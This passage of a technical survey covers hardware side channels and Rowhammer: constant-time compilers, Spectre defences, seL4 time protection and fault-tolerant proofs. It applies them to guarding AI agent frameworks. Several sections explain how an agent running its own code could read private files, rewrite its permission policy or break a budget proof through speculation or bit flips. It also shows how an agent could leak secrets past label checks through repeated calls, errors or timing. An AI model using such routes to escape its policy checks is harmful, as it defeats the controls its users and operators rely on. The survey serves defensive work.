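Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte addressed this problem in 2018 with a framework for proving that a step of compilation preserves countermeasures such as constant-time code, as *OblivIO* (2023) recounts. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) states the condition for deterministic languages in a convenient form. For every source program p there must be a function γₚ such that:

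if p leaks k from some starting state, then p↓ leaks γₚ(k) from the same state

Here p↓ is the compiled program. The function γₚ may reorder, remove or duplicate what the source leaks, as optimizations do, but it cannot depend on the secrets. If two runs of p differ only in their secrets and leak the same k, the compiled runs both leak γₚ(k), so they are also indistinguishable. No such function exists for the compiler that inserted a branch on b, because the source leaks the same k for both values of b while the compiled program leaks 0 in one run and 1 in the other.

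According to Barthe, existing verified compilers mostly preserve constant time. Machine-checked proofs now establish this for Jasmin, a language and compiler for cryptography, and for a slightly modified version of CompCert. In *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time*, Gu and Shacham (2023) extend this work toward both the source language and the hardware. They compile a constant-time dialect of WebAssembly, a portable format for code in browsers, to ARM machine code. An automatic tool checks the compiled code, which relies on a processor mode in which ARM promises that certain instructions take the same time for all data.

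Few developers use such compilers. Geimer and Maurice (2025), in *Fun with flags*, attribute this to limited support for different processors, slower compiled code, and the work of changing an established build system. They looked for a remedy that requires no changes to the source code or the compiler, and traced most of the leaks to a few optimization steps. Switching these off removed every compiler-made leak from the constant-time programs in their tests. With LLVM, the BearSSL library became 0.8% slower on average, or 3.3% slower if they also disabled vectorization, which processes several values at once. The measurements varied so much that these differences were not significant. However, the tests cannot rule out new leaks from optimizations that later compiler releases may add.

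A more durable solution is for the programmer to tell the compiler which choices must stay constant-time. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) presents a built-in function that does this, which every optimization step must leave intact. Similar earlier proposals did not get into LLVM. According to LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026), the new function was still in automated testing in May 2026, and the only test that failed on Linux was its own.

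These measures protect the keys that an agent's tools handle, such as those that encrypt a `send`, but not the documents that the agent reads. The length of a language model's reply depends on its context, so the time it takes to reply depends on those documents. Padding every reply to the greatest possible length would hide this, but few users would accept the longer waits.

### Spectre

The rules for constant-time code assume that a processor runs only the instructions the program calls for, but modern processors also run others. When a program reaches a branch whose outcome is not yet known, the processor predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it restores its registers and takes the other path. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) notes that designers had assumed wrong predictions did not affect security, because the processor undoes their results.

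But the processor does not remove data that discarded instructions can bring into the cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so later timings can reveal what the discarded instructions did. If they used a secret to decide which address to read, those timings can reveal information about the secret. In Spectre attacks, an attacker influences the processor's guesses so that it briefly does something the program forbids, such as reading past the end of a list before the check on the position has finished.

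The attack broke the guarantee of memory-safe programming languages that code can reach only the data the program gives it. Designers had expected this guarantee to keep data private even when code from mutually distrustful parties ran in one process. The language's checks still prevent a forbidden read from completing, but the processor can perform the read provisionally, and an attacker can then infer the value by timing operations.

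Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, describe what this meant for V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript from websites. They concluded that on the processors of the time, untrusted code in most languages with a timer could read all the memory of its own process. Making the timer less precise did not help enough, because a program can amplify a small difference until even a coarse clock detects it. They also built several defences into V8 and measured each on Octane, a JavaScript benchmark:

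| Defence | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| A barrier at every branch, where the processor must wait | 2.8 times |
| Retpolines, which replace jumps to computed addresses with a sequence that avoids the usual guess | 1.52 times |
| Masking every read that depends on a check, so that a wrong guess reads only harmless data | 19% |
| Masking positions in arrays only | 10% |

Each of these covers only some kinds of speculation. Mcilroy and colleagues found no workable software defence against one kind, in which the processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has taken effect. Even the defences that worked were fragile. An engineer added an optimization to V8's compiler that unintentionally removed some of them, much as compilers remove constant-time code.

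Chrome's developers therefore stopped relying on the programming language to keep data secret and put websites in separate processes. The judgement was about a single process on 2019 hardware, but the reasons for it still hold, because commercial processors still execute instructions speculatively and nobody has proved that they do so safely.

Such leaks undermine much of the protection that a secure compiler could give a component of an agent framework against hostile linked code. Suppose a policy check keeps a password in private memory but shares a process with a hostile library. Even if the compiler robustly preserves noninterference in a model without speculation, the library may learn the password on a real processor. The library still cannot change the password or the policy, because the processor discards writes that result from a wrong guess.

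### Contracts between software and processors

The usual description of a processor, its instruction set, specifies the result of each instruction but almost nothing about what others can observe. A leakage contract adds that information by listing what a program may reveal when it runs each instruction.

Reineke illustrates this with a small processor on which a division takes 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. A suitable contract treats every division as revealing its divisor. Under this contract, dividing a secret number by 7 is safe, because every run reveals 7, but dividing by a secret number is not. The contract is stricter than necessary, since an observer can learn only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. Under a more precise contract that exposes only this fact, dividing by a secret number that is always at least 2 would also be safe.

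The proof of secrecy then splits in two. Let s₁ and s₂ be starting states with the same contents in hidden components such as caches. Write leak(s) for what the contract says a run from s reveals, and atk(s) for what an attacker can observe on the real processor:

program: if pub(s₁) = pub(s₂), then leak(s₁) = leak(s₂)

processor: if leak(s₁) = leak(s₂), then atk(s₁) = atk(s₂)

Together these conditions imply that runs with equal public inputs look the same to the attacker. Programmers only have to prove the first condition and don't need to know how the caches work. Hardware designers prove the second, which also prevents them from unknowingly adding an optimization that opens a new leak. As in the xv6 proof, the two theorems can be combined because one assumes what the other proves, but here the definition they share covers leaks as well as results.

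Constant-time programming relies on a contract that covers only the instructions a program is supposed to run. Spectre exploits the fact that speculating processors do not satisfy this contract. Designers can change the processor to satisfy it, or extend the contract to include what wrongly guessed instructions reveal, which gives programmers more to prove. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) introduced a framework for such contracts and used it to compare proposed hardware defences. The framework covers both a trustworthy program that computes with secrets and a sandbox for a possibly malicious program. The sandbox case, which treats everything outside the sandbox as secret, is closer to the situation of an agent that runs code from strangers.

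*RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) makes the hardware responsible for keeping a program's secrets only if the program meets the software's side of the contract. The hardware doesn't have to protect a program whose waiting time depends on a secret.

Proving that the hardware meets its side of the contract takes the most work. According to Reineke, researchers have verified contracts for several simple open-source processors, including Ibex, and for a small one that runs instructions out of order. The methods do not yet scale to complex commercial processors, whose designs outsiders also cannot inspect. For these, researchers generate a program and two inputs whose runs should be indistinguishable to an attacker under a contract, then check whether they are on the real processor. Such tests have revealed previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors,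 but a processor that passes them could still leak when running other programs.

Intel and ARM now promise that certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, if software switches on a special mode. This is not a full contract, because it does not rule out variations caused by speculation. How to express these promises as leakage contracts is still an open question.

### Compiler defences against Spectre

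Until processors come with complete contracts, a compiler can add protection. The programmer reasons about ordinary execution, and the compiler ensures that speculation reveals nothing more. According to *SoK* (2021), if a program is constant-time without speculation, and the compiled program leaks nothing more under speculation, then the compiled program is constant-time under speculation too.

*Exorcising Spectres with Secure Compilers* (Patrignani and Guarnieri, 2019) examines whether real compilers achieve this for the original form of Spectre, which exploits a processor's guesses about branches. It uses the theory of robust preservation from the work on secure compilation, but with a source language that has no speculation and a target language in which every guess is wrong. Constant wrong guesses are the worst case, so the results hold however an attacker influences the guesses.

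| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Barriers inserted by Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler | Insecure, because it misses places that need them |
| Barriers inserted by Intel's ICC compiler | No speculative leaks |
| Speculative load hardening in the Clang compiler, which masks values after a wrong guess | Data read only because of a wrong guess stays secret, but data the program had already read may leak |
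| A version of load hardening that does not track guesses across function calls | Insecure |
| A stronger version proposed by Patrignani and Guarnieri | No speculative leaks |

These proofs avoid the comparison of two runs that usually makes secrecy laborious to prove. Patrignani and Guarnieri replace noninterference with a stricter rule about single runs. They label every value that depends on private data or on a wrong guess, and forbid the program to reveal labelled values while it speculates. A compiler that preserves this safety property also prevents the leaks. The crude policy of refusing every `send` after a secret read is likewise a stricter rule about single runs.

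These results apply only when the attacker's code runs in a separate process and the operating system blocks its direct access to the private memory. Under those conditions, the proofs show that the attacker cannot make a compiled component leak its data across the process boundary. They do not establish secrecy between pieces of code within one process, where the attacker's own instructions can execute speculatively.

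Processors also guess the targets of jumps, the addresses to which functions return, and whether a read depends on an earlier write. A defence that is secure against one kind of guess may fail when another kind occurs during the first. *Do You Even Lift?* (Fabian, Patrignani and colleagues, 2024) shows how to avoid writing a new proof for every combination. A compiler's security guarantee extends to a new kind of speculation if the compiler is secure under the original kind of speculation, it adds no leaks under the new kind, and the two kinds together cause no leak that neither causes alone.

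Fabian and colleagues applied this to nine defences and five kinds of speculation. Barriers and retpolines kept their guarantees in the combined model. Speculative load hardening did not, because it relies on a flag that records whether the processor has mispredicted, and a mispredicted jump can leave the flag with the wrong value. They checked the general theorems in the proof assistant Coq, but not the analysis of each defence. Their model includes every kind of speculation that had a formal description at the time, so a newly discovered kind would need its own formal description.

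The most robust defences are also the slowest. In the V8 measurements, barriers at every branch slowed programs by a factor of 2.8, and masking slowed them by 19%. The implementations differ from those in the proofs, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gap. Even the larger slowdown would hardly matter for a policy check, which is a small program that runs once per tool call, but it would matter a great deal for a tool that parses large files.

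### Time protection in seL4

An operating system can also address these leaks by keeping programs from sharing the hardware that leaks information. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) built mechanisms to do this in the seL4 kernel, whose secrecy proofs do not cover timing.

When the kernel switches from one group of programs to another, it clears the caches and predictors that belong to a single processor core. The time this takes would reveal how much there was to clear, so the kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed. Larger caches serve several cores and cannot be cleared at every switch, so the kernel divides them by giving each group memory whose contents can occupy only that group's part of the cache. Each group also gets its own copy of the kernel's code, because shared code would leave traces in the cache that other groups could detect.

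*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) formalizes these mechanisms in a way that can connect to seL4's existing secrecy proofs. The model treats how long something takes as an unknown function of the hardware's state, so it doesn't have to predict the duration. The proof shows that no other group's secrets can affect the part of the state the function depends on.

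Time protection leaves programs with smaller caches, which they must refill after each switch, and some idle time. The proof also depends on hardware that can clear or divide everything that affects timing. Wistoff and colleagues tested this on an open-source RISC-V core and found that software alone could not clear enough. Adding one instruction to the processor closed all five leaks they examined and required negligible extra hardware. Ordinary processors generally come without such an instruction or any promise that their existing ones clear everything, so time protection also needs a leakage contract.

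### Leaks between virtual machines

Cloud services often run each agent in its own virtual machine so that a flaw in one customer's kernel does not expose the others. The machines still share a physical processor, so this separation depends on whether the processor leaks information between them.

Firecracker, Amazon's program for starting small virtual machines quickly, is a common choice for such sandboxes. In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2023), Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues found that Firecracker itself gave little protection against Spectre and a related family of leaks from the processor's internal buffers. Users depended on the host's kernel and on updates from the processor's manufacturer for protection. One leak affected programs inside Firecracker's virtual machines but not programs outside them, and the defences Amazon recommended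 did not stop it. The results describe particular processors and software versions, so they are now mainly a warning against assuming that a virtual machine adds this kind of protection by itself.

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, exposed a gap in later defences. Processors could by then stop one program's guesses from influencing another's, but they did not fully separate a virtual machine from the ordinary host program that manages it. A malicious customer could use the gap to read that program's memory, which may hold secrets such as disk encryption keys. The researchers found the problem on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake processors. Linux developers changed the system to clear the branch predictor after a virtual machine stops running and before the managing program continues. The slowdown is marginal in common workloads but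 can be larger when the virtual machine makes heavy use of simulated devices, because control then passes to the managing program more often.

Both cases concern secrets, and neither let one customer directly rewrite another's files. For an agent bound only by rule 1, which limits it to reading files in the workspace, a patched virtual machine is still a strong barrier against ordinary attempts to open files outside it. Under rule 2, it is safer to keep valuable secrets on a different physical machine from untrusted code. Timing can still be observed over the network between them, but the two machines don't share a cache or branch predictor.

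### Which guarantees survive a clock

Full abstraction requires that compilation not help linked code tell components apart. It fails when lower-level code can measure time and source code cannot. Suppose two components give the same answers to every call, but one searches a list quickly and the other slowly. They are equivalent in a source language with no clock, but lower-level code with a clock can distinguish them. To prevent this, the compiler would have to give all equivalent components the same running time. No fixed amount of padding is enough, because somebody can always write an equivalent component that takes longer. The compiler also cannot convert all equivalent components into the same fast program, because no algorithm can recognize every equivalence.

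Safety properties survive timing leaks much better than secrecy does, for the same reason that integrity is easier to preserve. Linked code with a clock may learn a secret and publish it, but a source-level attacker without a clock could have published the same secret by guessing correctly. The clock gives an attacker information but does not by itself make the component do anything new, so every rule that the component obeys against all source-level attackers still holds.

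This result is weaker than it sounds for rule 1, because the rule concerns read events and a speculative read produces none. If another program on the machine has `/home/ana/letters.txt` in memory, an agent that runs its own code might learn part of the text without ever opening the file. The trace would still satisfy rule 1, but the letters would no longer be private. Rules about writes, deletions and payments do not have this weakness, because speculative ones never take effect.

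Rules that depend on a secret are an exception. Suppose a payment service accepts any request that carries the right access key. An attacker could in theory guess the key on the first try, so the rule "no payment without approval" does not hold against every possible attacker. Designers accept this because a blind guess at a random 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A side channel that reveals the key raises that probability to 1. In Ciliberto and colleagues' framework, for instance, an agent that learns a card number through the cache can pay a shop directly, so the budget guarantee fails.

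Hardware defences that protect a program's integrity can also depend on secrets. Some ARM processors attach a short cryptographic tag to pointers, the values that tell a program where to find data or code. If an attacker changes a pointer without knowing the right tag, the program crashes, which makes repeated guessing impractical. PACMAN, an attack that Ravichandran, Na and colleagues at MIT published in 2022, showed that speculation on Apple's M1 processor could reveal whether a guess was right without causing a crash, so an attacker could find the right tag and defeat the protection. The attacker still needed another software flaw to change the pointer, and Apple said that the issue alone was not enough to get past the operating system's protections.

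### Leaks through the tool calls

An agent can also leak secrets through which tool calls it makes and how many, regardless of how the processor behaves. CaMeL, an agent design that controls the flow of information, is an example. One language model plans the work from the user's request, and a second, which cannot call tools, handles untrusted text. Every value carries a label recording where it came from and who may see it, and the system checks these labels before each call. It blocks any call whose arguments contain a secret the recipient may not see.

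Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three ways in which a secret can still get out:

| Channel | How the secret shows | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The agent makes a harmless request as many times as a secret number says, and the recipient counts | Limit or combine the requests, or ask the user first |
| Errors | An operation fails only if a secret has a certain property, so others can see whether the agent continues | Return an error as an ordinary value and continue in the same way |
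| Timing | The agent's work takes longer for some secrets than for others | Pad the work to its longest duration |

They base these proposed remedies on earlier work in systems security and do not test them on CaMeL. They also recommend a machine-checked proof of noninterference, which would show whether any channels of the first two kinds remained.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a similar system deliberately designed to give a weaker guarantee. FIDES also labels data and checks the labels before each call, and the paper proves that it can enforce explicit secrecy. This property requires that, for the sequence of actions the agent takes in a given run, carrying out the same actions with different secrets leaves everything public unchanged. It does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of that sequence.

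For example, suppose the agent reads `keys.txt` and then contacts one public website if the first password begins with a vowel and another if it does not. Neither request contains any part of the password, so each sequence of actions satisfies explicit secrecy. Rule 2 forbids this because two runs with the same public inputs can contact different hosts.

Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would be too restrictive, since it would in effect ban publicly visible actions after any secret read, as the crude policy for rule 2 does. Their compromise is reasonable against the attacks they have in mind, in which text planted by an attacker makes an agent send out whole documents. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every such attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. The compromise is less suitable where a few bits are valuable, or where an attacker can collect one bit per run by making the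 agent repeat a task many times.

These leaks are easier to address than those in the processor, because the number and order of the calls already appear in the model's traces. A proof of rule 2 at the tool interface therefore covers repetition and errors as long as they affect what the agent sends. It does not cover timing or the length of encrypted network packets, which the FIDES model also leaves out. A gateway could hide much of this information by sending packets of one size at fixed intervals, but it would have to send dummy packets whenever the agent had nothing to send.

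## Memory errors and Rowhammer

Rowhammer changes values stored in memory, unlike a timing leak, which only reveals them. When a program repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells, bits in nearby rows can flip, even if those rows belong to another program or to the kernel. A flip can break rules about reads, writes and payments as well as rules about secrecy.

Every proof about a program starts from step rules, which define what each instruction does. Write m(a) for the value at address a, and m′ for the memory after the instruction. The step rules for memory are then:

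read from a: m′(b) = m(b) for every address b

write v to a: m′(a) = v, and m′(b) = m(b) for every other address b

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated that ordinary memory chips can violate both rules. A proof by induction over a run relies on every step preserving some condition. A flipped bit can make that condition false before the next step begins, and the proof then implies nothing about the rest of the run. Moon and Varshney exclude hardware faults from their theorem, and seL4's developers list correct hardware among their assumptions.

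A single flipped bit could lead to overspending in the payment ledger described by Ciliberto and colleagues, which held reservations of 900, 500 and 500 euros against a budget of 2,000. In binary, 900 is 1110000100, or 512 + 256 + 128 + 4. If the first bit flips to 0, the recorded reservation drops to 388 and the total falls from 1,900 to 1,388. The agent can then produce a valid proof, based on the altered ledger, that another 600 euros fits within the budget. The Airlock accepts the proof, and the client may have to pay 2,500 euros.

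### How one row disturbs another

Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the hardware regularly refreshes every cell by reading its value and writing it back. The cells lie in rows, and to reach any cell the chip must first open its whole row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Each change in that voltage slightly disturbs nearby cells and makes some of them leak faster. If the same row opens often enough before the next refresh, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that its bit changes. The disturbance gets harder to prevent as manufacturers make cells smaller and pack them more closely.

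Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from the three major manufacturers and produced errors in 110 of them. Every module made in 2012 or 2013 was vulnerable. The errors appeared only in rows other than the one being accessed. Different rows usually hold data from different parts of the system, so a program that reads only its own memory can corrupt data belonging to other parts of the system.

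The physics of Rowhammer is still under study. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) reports that earlier physical explanations do not account for all the main measurements, such as how many bits flip and in which direction. New simulations match those measurements better. A proof that allows for flips needs a description of which flips can occur, which for now comes mostly from testing chips.

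### Java's type system

Memory errors undermined a proved guarantee more than ten years before Kim and colleagues published their results. The Java Virtual Machine runs untrusted programs in the same process as trusted code and relies on its bytecode verifier's type check to keep them apart. Researchers had proved the type system sound, partly with machine-checked proofs. Soundness means that a program that passes the check never treats one type of data as another, so it cannot turn a number into a memory address and read private data there.

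Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) point out in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* that all these proofs assume the computer executes its instructions faithfully. The verifier checks a program only once. If a bit flips later, a reference to one object may lead to an object of a different type. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a program that passed the verifier and could use such errors to take over the virtual machine. On IBM's version, about 70% of single-bit errors in the process's memory were enough. For errors anywhere in the computer's memory, the figure was roughly a third on both IBM's and Sun's versions. The attack also worked with real hardware errors, though the researchers needed physical access to the computer to cause them.

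Memory errors in ordinary programs are far less dangerous. Xu, Chen and colleagues estimated in 2001 that a random error in the code of ssh, a program for logging in to other computers, would compromise its security about once in a thousand cases. The Java figure is much higher because the attacker writes the program and can arrange its data so that most errors are useful. An agent that can run its own code can arrange data in the same way.

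The verifier had worked correctly, so fixing it would not have helped. Govindavajhala and Appel instead recommended memory with error correction, together with software that logs errors and stops untrusted programs when errors become frequent. Error correction takes 12.5% more memory, which they estimated would add 3% to the price of a PC. That was probably more than the seller's profit, and most desktop computers lacked error correction. They also warned that the attack applies to other protections based on programming languages, including proof-carrying code.

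### Native Client's validator

Native Client was a Google sandbox for running machine code from untrusted sources. Its validator approved code to run only if every instruction belonged to a subset that Google considered safe. In a post for Google's Project Zero, Seaborn and Dullien (2015) pointed out that this design depended on memory changing only when a program writes to it. They used Rowhammer to turn approved instructions into unsafe ones and escaped the sandbox.

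Google then changed the validator to reject an instruction the attack relied on. This blocked the demonstrated attack but did not make the assumption true, and Seaborn and Dullien warned that there might be other ways to cause bit flips. The xv6 theorem depends on the same assumption, because if one of the kernel's compiled instructions changes in memory, the processor is running a program that nobody has verified.

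In a second attack, an ordinary Linux program gained access to all the computer's physical memory. The kernel keeps programs apart with page tables, which record the memory each program may use and are also stored in memory. A bit flip in the right entry gave the program access to memory the kernel had never assigned to it. An agent with such access could read `/home/ana/letters.txt` from memory, or rewrite the permission policy, without making a tool call. Google could not apply the Native Client remedy, because a kernel had no way to stop ordinary programs from using the instruction.

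Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested. They did not consider the sample representative, and they stressed that a test without flips does not prove a machine safe.

### DDR5 and graphics memory

DDR5, the current generation of main memory, has a built-in defence called target row refresh, in which the chip tries to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how this unpublished mechanism behaves and found that it has far fewer blind spots than the DDR4 version, but still enough for an attacker to flip bits. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the result as the first Rowhammer attack to gain higher privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5. Particle News' *Phoenix Rowhammer attack defeats DDR5 protections enabling rapid privilege escalation*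 reports that the attack succeeded on all 15 modules tested. SK Hynix made all of them, so the result does not show how common the problem is in DDR5 memory generally.

Graphics cards, which run most large AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) presents the first Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia card. The attack flipped up to eight bits and, by altering a model's stored numbers, reduced the model's accuracy by as much as 80%. Such damage can make an agent useless, but Moon and Varshney's theorem holds even for a corrupted model.

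University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes a later attack, GPUBreach, that could lead to a takeover of the whole computer. Nvidia had recommended switching on error correction, which stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a research computing organization. In August 2026, the Toronto researchers published GPUThor, which defeated that protection. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that, on four of Nvidia's workstation cards, an ordinary program on the card could take full control of the host computer with error correction enabled. If the agent framework runs on that host, the attacker can change the policy check, and the theorem no longer describes the program that is running.

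These were all demonstrations by researchers. An October news report in Russian, *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (Antipov, 2026), notes that AMD slowed DDR5 memory as a precaution although no real incidents had occurred, and that the slowdown was already affecting ordinary users.

### What the defences achieve

Error correction stores a few extra bits with each word of memory, typically 8 for every 64. The hardware sets these bits so that any two valid words differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, only the original word is a single change away, and the hardware restores it. If two bits flip, the result is at least two changes away from every valid word, so the hardware detects an error but cannot identify the original word. If three bits flip, the result can be one change away from a different valid word, and the hardware then changes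 it to that word by mistake.

In the GPUThor tests, error correction reduced the number of flips but changed two triple-bit errors to the wrong value (Amir, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, 2026). AMD says in *GPUHammer* that error correction on its cards will either fix or report corrupted data, but a code of this type guarantees that only for up to two flips in a word. DDR5 chips also correct some errors internally, but the Phoenix researchers at ETH Zurich said that this "does not stop RowHammer" (quoted in The Hacker News, *RowHammer Attack*, 2025).

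Refreshing every row more often leaves less time for disturbance to build up. Kim and colleagues found that a short enough interval eliminates the errors, but one badly affected module would have had to spend 11 to 35% of its time on refreshes, up from the normal 1.4 to 4.5%. A smaller increase may only delay the errors. After a firmware update that probably raised the refresh rate, one of Seaborn and Dullien's laptops took almost 40 minutes to show a bit flip instead of less than 5. Tripling the rate blocked the Phoenix attack in tests and slowed the computer by about 8.4%, according to Particle News, but a stronger attack might still work.

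Kim and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, PARA. Each time a row closes, the memory controller refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability p. If an attacker opens a row N times, the chance that a particular neighbour gets no refresh from PARA is:

(1 − p/2)ᴺ

With p = 1/1,000 and N = 100,000, fewer openings than the tested modules needed to produce an error, this probability is about 2 × 10⁻²². Even under constant attack, the chance of an error within a year would be about 1 in 10 trillion. In simulations with a higher p of 0.005, programs ran 0.2% slower on average.

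The calculation is sound, but N depends on the chip. If a newer chip were vulnerable after 10,000 openings, the same p would leave about a 0.7% chance of failure in every refresh interval, so the controller would need a larger p. The controller also needs information about which rows are physically adjacent, because manufacturers do not always number rows in their physical order.

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) does not depend on chance. Every row has a counter, and when a count gets too high, the chip signals the memory controller to pause while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows. In 2014, Kim and colleagues considered a counter for every row too expensive. The DDR5 standard added PRAC in April 2024, according to *ARTA* (2026). *Loaded Dice* (2026) cites two designs that remain secure even if fewer than 100 openings of a row can flip a bit. A proof about such a design can establish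 a limit on how many times a row opens before its neighbours are refreshed, but only measurements can show that the limit is low enough for a particular chip.

PRAC is still optional in DDR5, and many existing modules will remain in use for years. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) found that PRAC slowed programs by 8.4% on average even without an attack, because updating the counters takes time. The paper's own designs work in the memory controller, so they can also protect existing modules, and they caused no slowdown in ordinary use.

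### Faults by chance and faults by design

When hardware can fail, a guarantee can take the form of a probability. Suppose each operation has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault, independently of all the others. The chance of at least one fault in 100 million operations is then:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

A program with a perfect proof would therefore run without any fault about 90.5% of the time. Many faults are harmless, so the rule itself would hold more often than that. If the program can also tolerate a few faults, the assurance improves quickly:

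| Faults the program tolerates | Chance of more faults than that |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| One | 0.47% |
| Two | 0.015% |

Someone who can run programs on the machine can undermine this calculation without causing extra faults, by arranging data in memory so that a larger share of faults compromise the program. If one fault in a thousand does so, as in the ssh estimate, the chance of a compromise during the run is about 0.01%. If 70% do, as in the Java attack, it is about 6.8%. These rates come from different programs, so the comparison only illustrates how much the arrangement of data can matter.

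Rowhammer also lets an attacker cause faults and influence where they occur. Kim and colleagues ran the same test ten times on each of three modules, and between 73% and 78% of the cells that failed at least once failed in all ten runs. An attacker can therefore find out which cells flip and wait until one of them holds valuable data. The one-in-a-billion rate was measured under normal use, so it does not apply to the operations an attacker targets.

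Independence matters most when a system relies on redundancy. Suppose a program does each calculation twice and compares the results. The chance that both go wrong is:

P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

If faults are independent, the probability of the same fault occurring twice is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸. If whatever caused the first fault always causes it again, the second factor is 1, and repetition gives no protection because the two wrong results agree. Error correction has a similar weakness. Govindavajhala and Appel note that it was designed for natural faults, where three bit flips in one word are extremely unlikely without many single and double errors first as a warning. An attacker may be able to cause all three flips at once.

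PARA's calculation also assumes independence, but there the memory controller makes the random choices. The assumption remains reasonable during an attack as long as the attacker cannot predict or influence those choices.

Preventing attackers from running programs on the same hardware can keep faults close to their natural rate. In each Rowhammer attack described here, the attacker's program ran on the target computer or its graphics card. Brooker's gateway could run on a separate machine that accepts tool calls but executes no code from the agent. A bit flip on the agent's machine would then leave the policy unchanged.

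### Proofs that allow for faults

Proofs can also model faults. At each step, the machine either runs normally or has a fault that changes a stored value or an instruction's result. Unlimited faults could rewrite the whole program, leaving hardly any rule that could hold, so these proofs limit the number of faults in a run. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) calls this limit the fault budget and searches for ways to break a safety property within it.

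Let S be the running system and k the fault budget. A useful guarantee has this form:

for every run of S with at most k faults, the trace is a fault-free trace of S, or the beginning of one followed by an alarm

If S obeys rule 1 without faults, it therefore also obeys it with up to k faults. Every read in the beginning of a trace also appears in the full trace, and stopping with an alarm adds no reads. The program may fail to finish its task, but it never reads a file outside the workspace.

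For example, a program could keep two copies of the workspace path, compare them before each use, and stop if they differ. This would catch a single bit flip, but not the same bit flipping in both copies. With three copies and a majority vote, the program could continue after one flip, but if the same bit flipped in two copies, the vote would select the corrupted path.

The vote can also go wrong. Elsman (2007) discusses the faulty lambda calculus of Walker and colleagues, a minimal programming language for reasoning about faults. The calculus allows one fault per run and assumes that none occurs during voting, an assumption that Elsman suggests may require special hardware. Fault-tolerant typed assembly language applies similar reasoning to machine-level code. Its type rules can, for instance, require a program to check its own jumps, so that a program that passes the type check catches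 any jump to the wrong block of instructions before control leaves that block.

A compiler can insert such checks automatically. Working with a version of CompCert, the verified C compiler, Pesin, Boulmé and colleagues (2025) proved in *Formally verified hardening of C programs against hardware fault injection* that with their countermeasure, every attack in the model is either caught or has no observable effect. Chamois-CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* lists three protections in that version: checks on branches within a function, checks on calls between functions, and duplicated loads, which guard data read from memory. If both loads read the same cell, though, they cannot detect a flip that happened before the first load, so a proof about processor faults does not automatically cover Rowhammer.

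Extending these proofs to more faults is difficult, partly because faults can also hit the code that performs the added checks. *A tool assisted methodology to harden programs against multi-faults injections* (2023) notes that earlier proofs addressed only single faults, and gives each countermeasure a protection level, the number of faults it can withstand. Researchers have defended the single-fault limit on the grounds that two precisely timed faults require expensive equipment, which is reasonable for a smart card attacked in a laboratory. Rowhammer, however, needs only a program, and GPUThor has already caused three flips in one word. Against such attacks, an assumed limit on the number of faults is credible only if a separate mechanism enforces it, such as PRAC with a threshold low enough for the chip.

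This guarantee is not enough for Rule 2, under which nothing the agent sends may depend on a secret file. Kim and colleagues found that whether a cell flips often depends on the data in nearby cells. If those cells hold part of `keys.txt`, the passwords in it could determine whether the program stops with an alarm, and anyone waiting for its next message would see whether it stopped.
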